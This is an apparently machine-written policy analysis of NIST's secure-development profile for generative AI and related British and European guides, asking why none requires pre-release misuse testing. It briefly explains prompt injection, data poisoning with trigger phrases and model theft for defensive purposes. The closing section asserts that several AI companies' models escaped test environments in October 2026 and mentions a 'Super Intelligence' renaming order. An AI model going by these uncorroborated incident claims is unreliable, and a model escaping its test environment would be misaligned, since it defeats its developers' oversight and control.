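# Whether secure-development standards for generative AI should require pre-release misuse evaluation

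## What are secure-development standards and misuse evaluations?

A secure-development standard sets out practices for building software with fewer flaws that attackers can exploit. Its readers are the companies that make software and the organisations that buy it. Typical practices include identifying likely attacks during design, limiting who can change the code, and fixing flaws found after release.

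A pre-release misuse evaluation tests an AI model before its developer releases it. Testers measure how much the model could help someone who means to do harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They also check whether the developer's safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, would stop that person. The model's help is usually called "uplift", meaning how much more a person can accomplish with the model than with the tools already available.

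In the United States, an October 2023 executive order called for work on both secure-development standards and misuse evaluations for generative AI. This work produced separate documents, and the one on secure development does not call for misuse evaluations.

### How the Secure Software Development Framework works

The general American standard is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, drew its practices from existing guides. They wanted software makers to release fewer vulnerabilities, limit the damage when an attacker exploits one that nobody caught, and address root causes so that the same flaw does not recur. They use "vulnerability"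 broadly to include coding bugs, poor security settings, mistaken assumptions about whom to trust, and outdated risk analysis.

The practices fall into four groups, which NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page describes:

- Prepare the Organization: get people, processes and technology ready for secure development.
- Protect the Software: keep outsiders from tampering with its components or gaining access to them.
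- Produce Well-Secured Software: release software with as few vulnerabilities as possible.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities: find the flaws that survived into a release, fix them and prevent similar ones.

Each practice breaks down into tasks. Practice PW.1, for example, is to design software to meet security requirements and reduce security risks. One of its tasks, PW.1.1, is to use some form of risk modelling, such as threat modelling, in which developers work out who might attack the software and how. The task is accompanied by "notional implementation examples", which suggest tools or processes that could be used to carry it out, and by references to established guides on the same subject. NIST does not require any of the examples and accepts that other methods may work as well.

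The whole framework is deliberately loose in this way. Souppaya and colleagues specify outcomes and leave the techniques to the producer, so that a firm of any size, writing any kind of software, can use the list. NIST says the framework is a starting point for organisations to customise, not a checklist, and lets them weigh cost and feasibility when choosing practices, so two companies can both follow the SSDF and do rather different things.

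The framework is firmer about timing. Souppaya and colleagues recommend "shifting left", which means dealing with security as early in development as possible, because the same level of security generally takes more effort and money to reach later.

NIST adapts the SSDF to particular uses through "Community Profiles", which keep its practices and tasks and add advice for each use. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) wrote the profile for AI, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, hereafter "the AI profile"). They acknowledge as a limitation that both the profile and the SSDF address only cybersecurity risk.

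The parent framework is under revision. NIST released a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) for comment in December 2025. According to NIST slides, the draft adds two practices, one on continuously improving a company's security processes and one on reliable software updates. NIST planned to publish the final version by the end of March 2026, but its SSDF page, last updated in mid-April, still listed version 1.1 as final.

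### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

The SSDF and the AI profile are guidance that NIST wrote under its responsibilities in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. Organisations outside government may use them "on a voluntary basis", so a private company can ignore them without breaking the law.

A binding rule requires a defined class of people to do something, and some authority can act against those who don't. Its drafters must specify which companies it covers, what counts as compliance, and who checks, all of which guidance can leave open. "Adopt the practices that suit your risks" is reasonable advice but would work poorly as a legal duty, because an inspector could hardly ever show that a company had broken it. Guidance can become binding if a buyer writes SSDF practices into a contract or a legislature writes a voluntary standard into a statute.

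### Harm to a model and harm done with it

A coding assistant built on a language model can read a programmer's files, search the web, write code and run commands.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. For example, a programmer asks an AI assistant how to use a software library, and the assistant opens a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions to copthe programmer's passwords to an outside address. The assistant follows them because the programmer's request and the attacker's text both reach the model as ordinary language. Booth and colleagues identify this blurring of the line between code and data as a challenge unique to AI systems. Stealing a model's weights (the numerical values that determine its outputs) and tampering with its training data belong in the same category. In each case an attacker harms the model or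 the system around it, and its owner and users suffer first.

Now suppose there is no malicious page. The programmer asks the same assistant to find a weakness in a hospital's network and write a program to exploit it, and the assistant succeeds. It did what its user asked, without being hijacked, and the victim is a hospital that may never have heard of it. This is misuse, meaning harm done with a model.

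The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary NIST guidelines numbered AI 800-1, deals with this second kind of harm, in which people deliberately use a model to damage public safety or national security. The scenarios range from weapons development and cyberattacks to sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. The guidelines cover only "marginal risk", the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. If the programmer could have attacked the hospital just as easily with existing hacking tools, the assistant has added little marginal risk.

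The two harms call for different tests. To check for prompt injection, testers plant a malicious page and watch whether the assistant acts on it. If it does, the developer might limit what the assistant can do after reading untrusted text, or make it ask the programmer before it sends anything out. Even if these fixes work, they may not make the hospital any safer, because there the instruction came from the legitimate user. To check for misuse, testers have to find out how good the model is at attacking networks, what the same person could manage without it, and whether it still refuses when the request is reworded. The Institute warns that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once someone reframes the request.

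Theft of a model can also lead to misuse, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model outside the developer's account monitoring and use it against third parties. For that reason, the Institute's seven objectives for managing misuse include protection from unauthorised access, although preventing theft is also a standard aim of software security.

### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

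President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It gave American policy the term "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without labels that people supply). It must contain at least tens of billions of parameters and apply across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The order listed three examples of such dangers:

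- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

The list covers more than misuse. Weapons and cyberattacks involve a person who means harm, but a model might escape human control without anyone intending harm. The definition also applies regardless of safeguards, so a model that could give expert help with a nerve agent meets it even if the developer has trained the model to refuse.

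Section 4.1 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce several kinds of guidance. One instruction was to develop a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST released that companion, the AI profile, on 26 July 2024, the day of the deadline. A separate instruction was to establish guidelines that would enable developers to conduct "AI red-teaming tests", including guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cites this instruction as a basis for AI 800-1. The section also directed NIST to begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, chemical, biological and other threats.

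"Red-teaming" can refer to different kinds of tests. The order defined it as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, most often by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's methods, and its examples include both unforeseen system behaviour and risks from misuse. This definition covers both planting a malicious web page for the coding assistant and asking the assistant to attack a hospital. A company that says it has red-teamed its model may have done only one of these tests.

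None of this guidance bound private developers. The order's mandatory requirements were in section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. That section directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report to the federal government if they were developing dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to do so. They had to describe their training activities, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and submit red-team results and any steps they had taken in response.

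This was closer to a duty to disclose than a duty to test. Until NIST issued its red-teaming guidance, a company had to report the results of any tests it had conducted on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. Once the guidance existed, the company would have to report how its model performed in tests based on it. That wording comes closer to presupposing tests, but the section did not make release depend on the results.

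Nobody can be sure whether a model has dangerous capabilities before it is tested, so the order used the amount of computation in training to trigger the reporting duty until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed adding the reporting requirements to federal regulations.

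### What the revocation changed

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He also told his policy advisers to review what agencies had done under the orders he was revoking. A second order, 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, called for a review of all actions taken under Order 14110. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, any action that officials found to conflict with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Neither order automatically withdrew NIST's documents.

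The revocation left the AI profile intact. NIST had issued it under the 2014 security statute as well as in response to the order, and continued to list it as final. AI 800-1 was in a weaker position because it was still a draft. That draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was open for comment until 15 March 2025, almost eight weeks after the revocation. The Institute had also cited other authority for the guidelines, including the National AI Initiative Act, so they did not depend on the order alone.

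Order 14110 had directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers to report test results, and that direction ended with the order. The proposed regulation did not replace it because a proposal is not binding. Only the voluntary part survived. Order 14409, issued in 2026, did not reintroduce mandatory requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it expands voluntary national-security oversight of advanced models but stops short of formal licensing or preclearance.

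The NIST centre that drafted AI 800-1 began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. By June 2025, NIST was presenting plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with an order of 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order's text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

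### Two separate questions

Order 14110 put secure-development practices in one provision, guidelines for red-teaming in another and the duty to report results in a third. A person could think that every developer of a dual-use foundation model should have to test it for misuse, but want the duty set by statute and the AI profile limited to cybersecurity. Someone else might want NIST to add misuse testing to the profile as advice and oppose any legal duty. Whether to require misuse evaluation before release is therefore a separate question from whether a secure-development standard is the right place for the requirement.

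## What does NIST's secure-development profile for generative AI cover, and what does it omit?

The AI profile is a table of 48 tasks. Forty-two come from version 1.1 of the SSDF, three of them with altered wording, and six are new. Booth and colleagues wrote it for companies that train generative models, companies that build those models into other software, and customers who buy that software. A coding assistant, for example, may run one company's model inside another company's program. For such cases they suggest an agreement between the customer and its suppliers on who carries out each task and how each party will attest that it has done so.

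The new tasks reflect how language models differ from ordinary programs. A company can do much to secure an ordinary program by guarding and checking its code, but a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which result from training on data that may come from unknown or untrusted sources. Five of the new tasks deal with data and weights. PS.1.2 and PS.1.3 call for protecting them from unauthorised access and changes, and PW.3.1, PW.3.2 and PW.3.3 call for vetting and preparing data before training. Another new task, PO.5.3, calls for monitoring development environments for suspicious activity.

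Booth and colleagues concede that the SSDF's methods don't fully suit model training. Developers can track each change to the source code that defines a model, but training produces the final weights, and tracking everything that went into them is much harder. They advise companies to apply secure practices as far as they can and to document what those practices do not cover.

### Priorities and labels

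Every task has a priority. "High" means that the task is critically important to the security of model development compared with other tasks. "Medium" means that it directly supports that security, and "low" means that it is useful but generally no more important than most other tasks. The 48 tasks divide like this:

| Group | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization | 8 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
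| Protect the Software | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| All groups | 21 | 22 | 5 | 48 |

Booth and colleagues rate 21 tasks as high priority, so their ratings are of limited help to a small firm deciding what to do first. They offer the ratings only as a starting point from which organisations can set their own. The ratings emphasise work before release, since only two of the nine tasks for responding to vulnerabilities are high priority.

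Most tasks also come with advice specific to AI. An "R" marks a recommendation, which the organisation should follow, a "C" marks a consideration, which it should consider following, and an "N" marks a note, which only adds information. In task PS.1.1, on storing code securely, recommendation PS.1.1.R4 is to permit only indirect access to a model's weights, so that people use the model without handling the file that contains the weights. Consideration PS.1.1.C1 is to think about preventing all human access to them.

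Organisations may adapt or omit what they "should do" as well as what they "should consider doing", so the distinction matters less than it might seem. For ten of the tasks, Booth and colleagues add no AI-specific advice and refer the reader to the SSDF.

The profile also describes what to do more than how to do it. NIST was considering adding implementation examples in a later version. For now, a column of references links tasks to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and a list of ten common types of vulnerability in language-model applications, published by the software-security group OWASP.

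### Prepare the Organization

These tasks concern the company more than any particular model. Under PO.1, developers write down the security requirements for their tools and products, including those from laws, contracts or standards, and pass the relevant ones to suppliers. Under PO.2, they assign responsibilities and train staff, including on threats to AI models and possible ways of reducing them. Under PO.3, they automate security work, because model development often happens on a scale that makes manual checking laborious. The tools should produce evidence, such as a record attesting to the origin and integrity of a training dataset.

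PO.5 covers the computer systems a company uses to train, build and test its models. Developers should keep these systems separate where feasible and give each person and program only the access it needs ("least privilege"). They should also limit how heavily people can use a model during its development. Under PO.5.3, monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold, though Booth and colleagues do not specify the threshold.

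A company could follow one recommendation in this group, on guardrails, without considering what a customer might do with the model. Under PO.4.1, which covers setting criteria for software security checks, companies should "implement guardrails and other controls" throughout AI development. AI developers often use "guardrails" for the refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, but Booth and colleagues do not define the word, so controls on a company's own engineers could satisfy the recommendation.

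### Protect the Software

The central task here is PS.1.3, protecting weights and configuration settings from unauthorised access and changes. It has high priority. Companies should store weights separately from training data and restrict access to them under the rule of least privilege. They should then add protections in proportion to the risk, and Booth and colleagues list several:

- encryption;
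- cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that reveal whether anyone has altered it;
- digital signatures, which let a recipient check who issued the file;
- a requirement that more than one person authorise access;
- "air-gapped" environments, which have no connection to outside networks.

Part of the advice depends on whether the company publishes its weights. The profile recommends monitoring the confidentiality of weights only for closed models, since published weights are not confidential. Monitoring their integrity applies to open-weight models too, because an altered copy could harm whoever downloads it. PS.2.1 recommends hashes or signatures that let a customer confirm that a model is the genuine release. None of the 48 tasks covers the decision whether to publish weights.

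Under PS.1.2, developers should also protect the data they use to train, test, fine-tune and align a model, and monitor it for changes. Under PS.1.1.R3, they should keep reward models, which score a model's answers during training, separate from the model and the data. An intruder who altered a reward model could change what the main model learned without touching that model or the data.

Developers should also archive each release, along with a description of the whole training process and the reasons for choosing the model (PS.3.1), and track where a model and its components came from (PS.3.2). According to the advice on PS.3.2, a company that has trained a model on sensitive data, such as health records or payment card details, should decide whether to restrict the model to people who already have access to that data.

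### Produce Well-Secured Software

This is the largest group, and it contains the tasks where a reader might expect to find misuse evaluation. It begins with PW.1.1, the task on risk modelling. Booth and colleagues recommend including threats specific to AI models, and they give seven examples:

- poisoning of training data;
- malicious code or other unwanted content in inputs and outputs;
- prompts that overload a system and make it unavailable;
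- attacks through suppliers;
- unauthorised disclosure of information;
- theft of model weights;
- mistakes in setting up data pipelines.

NIST's profile recommends that developers consider updating the risk model for later versions of the AI model and checking that the AI does not make significant security decisions without a person involved.

PW.3, the only entirely new practice, is meant to keep out data that would damage a model's cybersecurity. In a poisoning attack, for instance, someone adds examples to the training data that make a coding assistant write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears. The assistant may work normally otherwise, so the problem can be hard to notice after training.

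Under PW.3.1, developers check data for poisoning, tampering, bias and excessive uniformity before using it. They might run software that flags unusual entries, filter the data, or have a person examine it. Under PW.3.2, they record where data came from and which data have no known origin, since origins cannot always be verified. Under PW.3.3, they add adversarial samples (inputs designed to make a model fail) to training and testing so that the model resists attacks better.

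Companies often start from somebody else's model. They should verify its origin and integrity and test it thoroughly for vulnerabilities and malicious content before using it (PW.4.4). The code around a model should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, and clean or discard the problematic ones (PW.5.1). Companies should also scan every AI model for malware, backdoors and other security problems (PW.7.2).

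PW.8 covers testing, and both of its tasks have high priority. PW.8.1 is to decide whether to test executable code beyond earlier reviews and, if so, which kinds of test to use. Booth and colleagues say that companies should include AI models in their testing policies, and they name six options: unit testing (checking parts separately), integration testing (checking parts together), penetration testing (trying to break in), red teaming, use case testing, and adversarial testing. They do not say which of these a dual-use foundation model needs.

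Under PW.8.2, a company should design and run the tests, document the results, and record the recommended fixes. It should test all its AI models under its own policies and repeat the tests whenever it retrains a model or adds new data sources. Repeating the tests is sensible for any kind of model evaluation, because further training can change behaviour that was acceptable in earlier tests. But the company's own policies determine what it tests for.

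### Respond to Vulnerabilities

Under RV.1, companies should keep looking for flaws that survive into the finished product by monitoring inputs and outputs, scanning models frequently, conducting periodic audits and following databases of known vulnerabilities and incidents. They should also tell users, meaning the organisations that buy a model or build products on it, how to report problems. The reporting channel is therefore for a software firm that finds a security flaw, and Booth and colleagues do not propose one for outsiders whom someone has harmed with the model.

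RV.2.2, on planning and carrying out a response, has high priority. Suppose researchers find a phrase that makes a coding assistant insert weaknesses into the programs it writes. An engineer could patch the faulty lines in conventional software, but a model's fault may lie in its weights, and removing it may require retraining. Booth and colleagues advise companies to account for the time and expense of rebuilding.

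The profile also recommends that companies set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. It suggests they consider being ready to stop at any time and to continue their work by other means until they have dealt with the risks.

The profile's closest thing to a rule about when a model is too risky to use applies after someone has discovered a vulnerability, and it concerns whether to keep using the model or withdraw it. The profile has no matching task for deciding, before release, what level of dangerous capability would be unacceptable.

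The remaining tasks, under RV.3, are to trace vulnerabilities to their causes and prevent similar ones. Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the training data can help, which is one practical reason to archive it.

### Where misuse evaluation is missing

A company that carries out all 48 tasks on its coding assistant will have protected the weights, vetted the training data, tested for vulnerabilities and set criteria for withdrawing the model. It may still not know whether the assistant could break into a hospital's network if a user asked it to.

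The word "misuse" does not appear in the profile. That would matter little if its tasks covered misuse in other words, so the closest tasks need checking.

Threat modelling under PW.1.1 could cover misuse, but its example threats are mostly attacks on the model, its data or its suppliers, and mistakes by its developers. One example, "other unwanted content in inputs and outputs", is vague enough that a company could read it to include working instructions for an attack on a hospital. Booth and colleagues mention "undesirable or objectionable output" in their introduction, but they mean output from queries crafted to produce it, and they turn next to injection attacks. A company already worried about misuse could address it under this task, but the task would probably not prompt a company that had never considered misuse to start.

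The testing tasks have the same difficulty. PW.8.1 includes red teaming, but it belongs to a practice for finding vulnerabilities and checking that software meets security requirements. In the glossary, Booth and colleagues define AI red-teaming using Executive Order 14110's general statement about finding flaws and vulnerabilities, but they omit the order's examples, which included risks from misuse.

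In February 2024, before NIST published the draft, the AI policy research institute IAPS (2024) told the agency that practitioners used "red-teaming" for many distinct techniques. It urged NIST to define and distinguish them, and to include guidance on realistically simulating determined, well-resourced adversaries to identify catastrophic misuse. The profile contains no guidance on simulating such adversaries, and a company can follow PW.8.1's recommendation by red-teaming its assistant only for prompt injection.

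The profile's scope explains part of the gap. Booth and colleagues exclude deployment and operation, the stages at which many safeguards against misuse operate, such as monitoring customers' accounts. But they expressly include model evaluation in development, and a developer could measure an assistant's ability to attack networks at that stage. Excluding deployment therefore does not explain why the profile omits pre-release misuse evaluation.

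The profile leaves out misuse because it is restricted to cybersecurity. Booth and colleagues acknowledge many other types of "risks to AI systems", such as data privacy, intellectual property and bias, but they do not mention people using a model to hurt others. The phrase "risks to AI systems" also describes misuse poorly, because in the hospital case the AI system is in no danger.

NIST's profile is not limited strictly to security. PW.3.1 includes checking training data for bias, and the recommendation in PS.3.2 on models trained on sensitive data serves privacy as much as security. The profile therefore touches on other risks where they arise during development. It recommends that a company consider limiting access to a model because of the data it learned from, but makes no similar recommendation about a model that could help someone build a weapon.

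For risks outside cybersecurity, Booth and colleagues refer readers to other NIST publications. These include the AI Risk Management Framework and its playbook, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and guidance on bias, privacy, suppliers and enterprise risk. They also include the Generative AI Profile, which discusses chemical and biological dangers, but not AI 800-1, NIST's draft guidance on misuse.

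Timing may explain why the secure-development profile does not cite AI 800-1, NIST's main guidance on testing for misuse. NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1 on 26 July 2024, the same day as the final profile, so Booth and colleagues had no public version to cite while writing. Its draft status would not have ruled it out, since their reference to the Generative AI Profile also links to a draft. Still, a developer who follows every suggestion for further reading in the profile will not find AI 800-1.

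### The objection to the April 2024 draft

While NIST was still taking comments on the April 2024 draft, one reader objected online that it completely avoided the possibility that releasing a dual-use model could be dangerous. The reader also complained that the draft did not call for anyone to evaluate the impact of such models before use, and considered this a remarkable failure by NIST.

NIST did not change the document's purpose after public comment. Booth and colleagues announced the draft as a set of additions to the SSDF "specific to AI model development", intended for model producers, system producers and buyers. The final version's abstract has the same description and audiences. NIST closed the comment period on 2 June and published the final text less than eight weeks later.

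The objection is slightly overstated as a description of the final text, but right in substance. The glossary reproduces the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its examples of serious dangers, but the 48 tasks do not use that definition. The profile gives plenty of advice on evaluating a model before release, all of it about whether the model is secure.

The obvious defense of this omission is that NIST followed the president's instructions. Executive Order 14110 covered the SSDF companion and the red-teaming guidelines in separate clauses, and NIST listed AI 800-1 as work under the red-teaming clause. The SSDF had always been about software vulnerabilities. If the companion had included a method for measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons, it would have duplicated the AI Safety Institute's work and probably been worse.

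This is a good defence of NIST against the charge of carelessness, because it explains why one document covers theft of a model and another covers what people do with it. It is less help to a company that picks up the profile because its title mentions dual-use foundation models and assumes that it contains NIST's advice on making them safe. Without going beyond the order's instructions, NIST could have given that company what it needed, which was a statement that the profile's tasks do not include misuse testing and a reference to where NIST covers it.

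The reply also depends on the companion document, the misuse guidelines, which NIST left in draft. If NIST had finished both documents, a developer could have used them together.

### The revision of the SSDF

NIST has since drafted an update to the parent framework, SSDF version 1.2 (Booth and colleagues, December 2025), in response to Executive Order 14306, which called for updated guidance on developing and delivering software securely and reliably. The draft adds a practice on continuous improvement (PO.6), with three tasks, and one on software updates (PS.4), with four. Under PS.4, companies should test updates and deliver them responsibly so that customers can keep operating, and should preferably let customers control when and how their software changes.

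According to NIST, the draft also revises the wording of examples for six existing tasks and adds new examples for seven. The seven include PW.1.1 on threat modelling and PW.8.2 on testing, where advice on misuse could go. But NIST's stated reason for the revision was the reliability and security of software. It asked reviewers only whether the new practices, PO.6 and PS.4, had the right tasks and whether the secure and reliable delivery of software called for other changes. Neither practice addresses how a customer might harm other people with a product that works as intended.

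PS.4 could still matter to companies that use AI. An update that fixes a security flaw may also change the model's answers. Control over when to update would let a business that relies on the model test the new version first. The AI profile already recommends retesting a model after retraining, but it has no AI-specific advice on PS.4 because it supplements version 1.1, which does not include PS.4.

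Comments on the draft closed at the end of January 2026, and NIST missed its March target for the final version. NIST still described version 1.2 as "undergoing final editorial review" on a status page updated on 12 November 2026.

NIST has not announced a revision of the AI profile. A March 2026 copy of the project's publication list shows the July 2024 text as final, and by April the only later entry on NIST's *News and Updates* page for the SSDF was about the draft of version 1.2. Other organisations can write their own SSDF profiles and could add misuse testing without waiting for NIST, but as of its April 2026 update, NIST knew of no third-party profiles.

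## Do other secure-development guides ask for misuse evaluation?

A developer who noticed the gap in NIST's AI profile might look for the missing advice in other security guides. This section looks at what each guide protects, what testing it calls for before release, and whether that testing covers how much a model could help a malicious user. The main British and European guides do not ask for a test of such misuse, although the earlier guide comes closer to asking for one than the later guide does.

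### The 2023 international guidelines

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released joint guidelines in November 2023. According to CISA (2023), 23 cybersecurity organisations signed them, including agencies from Chile, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that contributed.

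NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* follow the SSDF closely and cover a system from design to maintenance. The agencies wrote them to help providers build AI systems that work as intended, stay available and do not reveal sensitive data to unauthorized people. The guidelines are mainly for providers that use hosted models or access a model through another company's API. Such a provider can test its own product, but the company that trained the model is usually better placed to find out everything the model can do.

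The advice on testing is a single sentence under the heading "Release AI responsibly". Providers should release models, applications or systems "only after subjecting them to appropriate and effective security evaluation". The agencies give benchmarking and red teaming as examples. This is firmer than NIST's AI profile in one respect, because it makes evaluation a condition of release. But the agencies do not say what result should stop a release, and they leave the provider to judge what is "appropriate and effective".

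The same sentence mentions, in parentheses, other tests that are "out of scope for these guidelines, such as safety or fairness". It does not name misuse, but AI developers generally treat misuse as a safety matter, so misuse testing is probably out of scope too. The wording suggests that providers should also run these other tests, and that the agencies expected someone else to explain how.

The rest of the text gives little support for counting a check of whether a coding assistant can break into a hospital as a security evaluation, although a reader could argue that it is one because the hospital's security is at stake. For help with testing, NCSC and CISA refer readers to six open-source projects, including CleverHans and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Most of these are for feeding a model inputs designed to fool it, to find out how easily an attacker could defeat the model.

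The advice on threat modelling is similarly limited. Providers are advised to consider harm to users, organisations and "wider society", but only harm that would follow if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". This leaves out an assistant that competently writes an attack at its user's request, because the assistant has not been compromised and anyone who knew its abilities would have expected it to succeed.

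Even so, right after the advice on release, the agencies tell providers to apply controls that prevent "the use or deployment of your system in malicious ways". They also recommend telling users which uses are prohibited, making users opt in to riskier capabilities, and logging inputs so that the provider can investigate "compromise or misuse". A company that followed this advice would have some protection against the hospital attack and a record to examine afterwards. But the agencies do not ask providers to check whether the controls would stop a determined user, or whether the model is capable enough to need stronger ones.

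NCSC and CISA list assessments with "information about potentially unsafe capabilities and failure modes" among the assets to protect, because an attacker could exploit them. The agencies assume that a provider may have studied dangerous capabilities, but they never ask providers to produce such an assessment.

### The British code and the European standard

The UK government followed the guidelines with a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then wrote a formal standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes the standard as building on both earlier texts. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the current version, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish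 or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. Each has numbered provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. This makes the standard more precise than the 2023 guidelines, which give only advice. The requirements bind only companies that want to claim conformity, and ETSI has a separate specification for assessing those claims.

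The guide aims "to help protect AI systems". The main testing provision, in Principle 9, is that every model, application or system released to operators (the organisations that deploy it) or users shall "have been tested as part of a security assessment process". Operators shall also test a system before deployment, with the developer's support. Developers and operators should both use independent security testers with relevant skills. Developers should share their findings with operators and treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests.

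ETSI also recommends checking whether a model's outputs let anyone reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data, and whether they give operators or users "unintended influence over the system". Both checks concern harm to the AI system. A working program for breaking into the hospital's network could pass both, since it reveals nothing about the model and gives the user no control over it.

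ETSI also requires developers to manage the security risks of models with "superfluous functionalities, where increased functionality leads to increased risk". Its example is a model that can handle several types of data, such as text and images, in a system that needs only one. A coding assistant's skill at finding software flaws is harder to call superfluous, because it helps programmers fix flaws as well as helping criminals exploit them. A company could interpret the provision broadly enough to cover misuse, but ETSI gives no method for measuring how much the skill would help criminals.

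The standard is weaker on misuse in general than the 2023 guidelines, with no equivalent of their advice to prevent malicious use. Under the standard, developers and operators should tell users about prohibited uses, and developers should include "guardrails" in their documentation, but it has no provision for testing whether the guardrails work.

ETSI's scheme gives the hospital a small role as an "affected entity". This category is separate from developers, operators, data custodians and users, and includes those who may never interact with the system. ETSI says developers and operators should support affected entities during and after a cyber security incident. If an attack that someone carried out with the assistant counts as such an incident, the hospital could expect some help once the damage was under way.

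ETSI also knew of at least one policy on dangerous capabilities. Its reading list includes the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI tests its models for severe risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. ETSI cites the framework under the principle on designing a secure system, but not under the principle on testing.

### NIST's newer cybersecurity drafts

NIST is writing a second AI profile, based on its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which is for any organisation managing cyber risk, whether or not it makes software. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. In March 2026, NIST's project page still listed only that draft.

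The draft has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwarting AI-enabled Cyber Attacks". The third, unlike NIST's secure-development profile, covers people who use AI to do harm, but from the perspective of the organisations they attack. The hospital could use this advice to prepare for intruders who have AI assistance. The company that trained the coding assistant instead needs to find out how much its model would help those intruders.

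NIST is also preparing "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI systems. It scheduled an update on them for a workshop in January 2026. Their name emphasizes protecting the system.

The three official guides compare as follows:

| Guide | What it protects | Testing before release | Does it cover help to malicious users? |
|---|---|---|---|
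| NCSC and CISA, 2023 | AI systems that "function as intended" and keep data confidential | "appropriate and effective security evaluation" | No. Asks for controls on malicious use, but puts "safety or fairness" tests out of scope |
| ETSI, 2025 | "AI models and systems" | "tested as part of a security assessment process" | No. Output checks look for reverse engineering and "unintended influence over the system" |
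| Megas and colleagues, 2025 draft | AI system components, and organisations facing attackers who use AI | Not one of the three focus areas | "Thwarting AI-enabled Cyber Attacks" is about defending against such users |

### Industry guidance

Official and industry guidance overlap a good deal. For its testing principle, ETSI cites Google's Secure AI Framework and OWASP's reference work, the AI Exchange.

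OWASP's list of ten vulnerabilities, which the AI profile refers to, has the same limit as the official guides. A team could work through all ten and learn little about how useful its product is to a criminal.

*AI Incident Response* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, covers what to do after something goes wrong. It gives advice on dividing responsibilities between AI providers and their customers, communicating with regulators, and sharing information with other organisations. It aligns this advice with SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. The advice could help a company limit the damage from an incident, which is different from measuring a model's dangerous capabilities before release.

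### The October 2026 incident practices

All the guides discussed so far are mainly about protecting AI systems or protecting organisations from attackers. On 16 October 2026, after several AI companies had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written by NIST's CAISSI, CISA and a security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA). It contains ten voluntary practices and covers harm that the AI system itself may cause.

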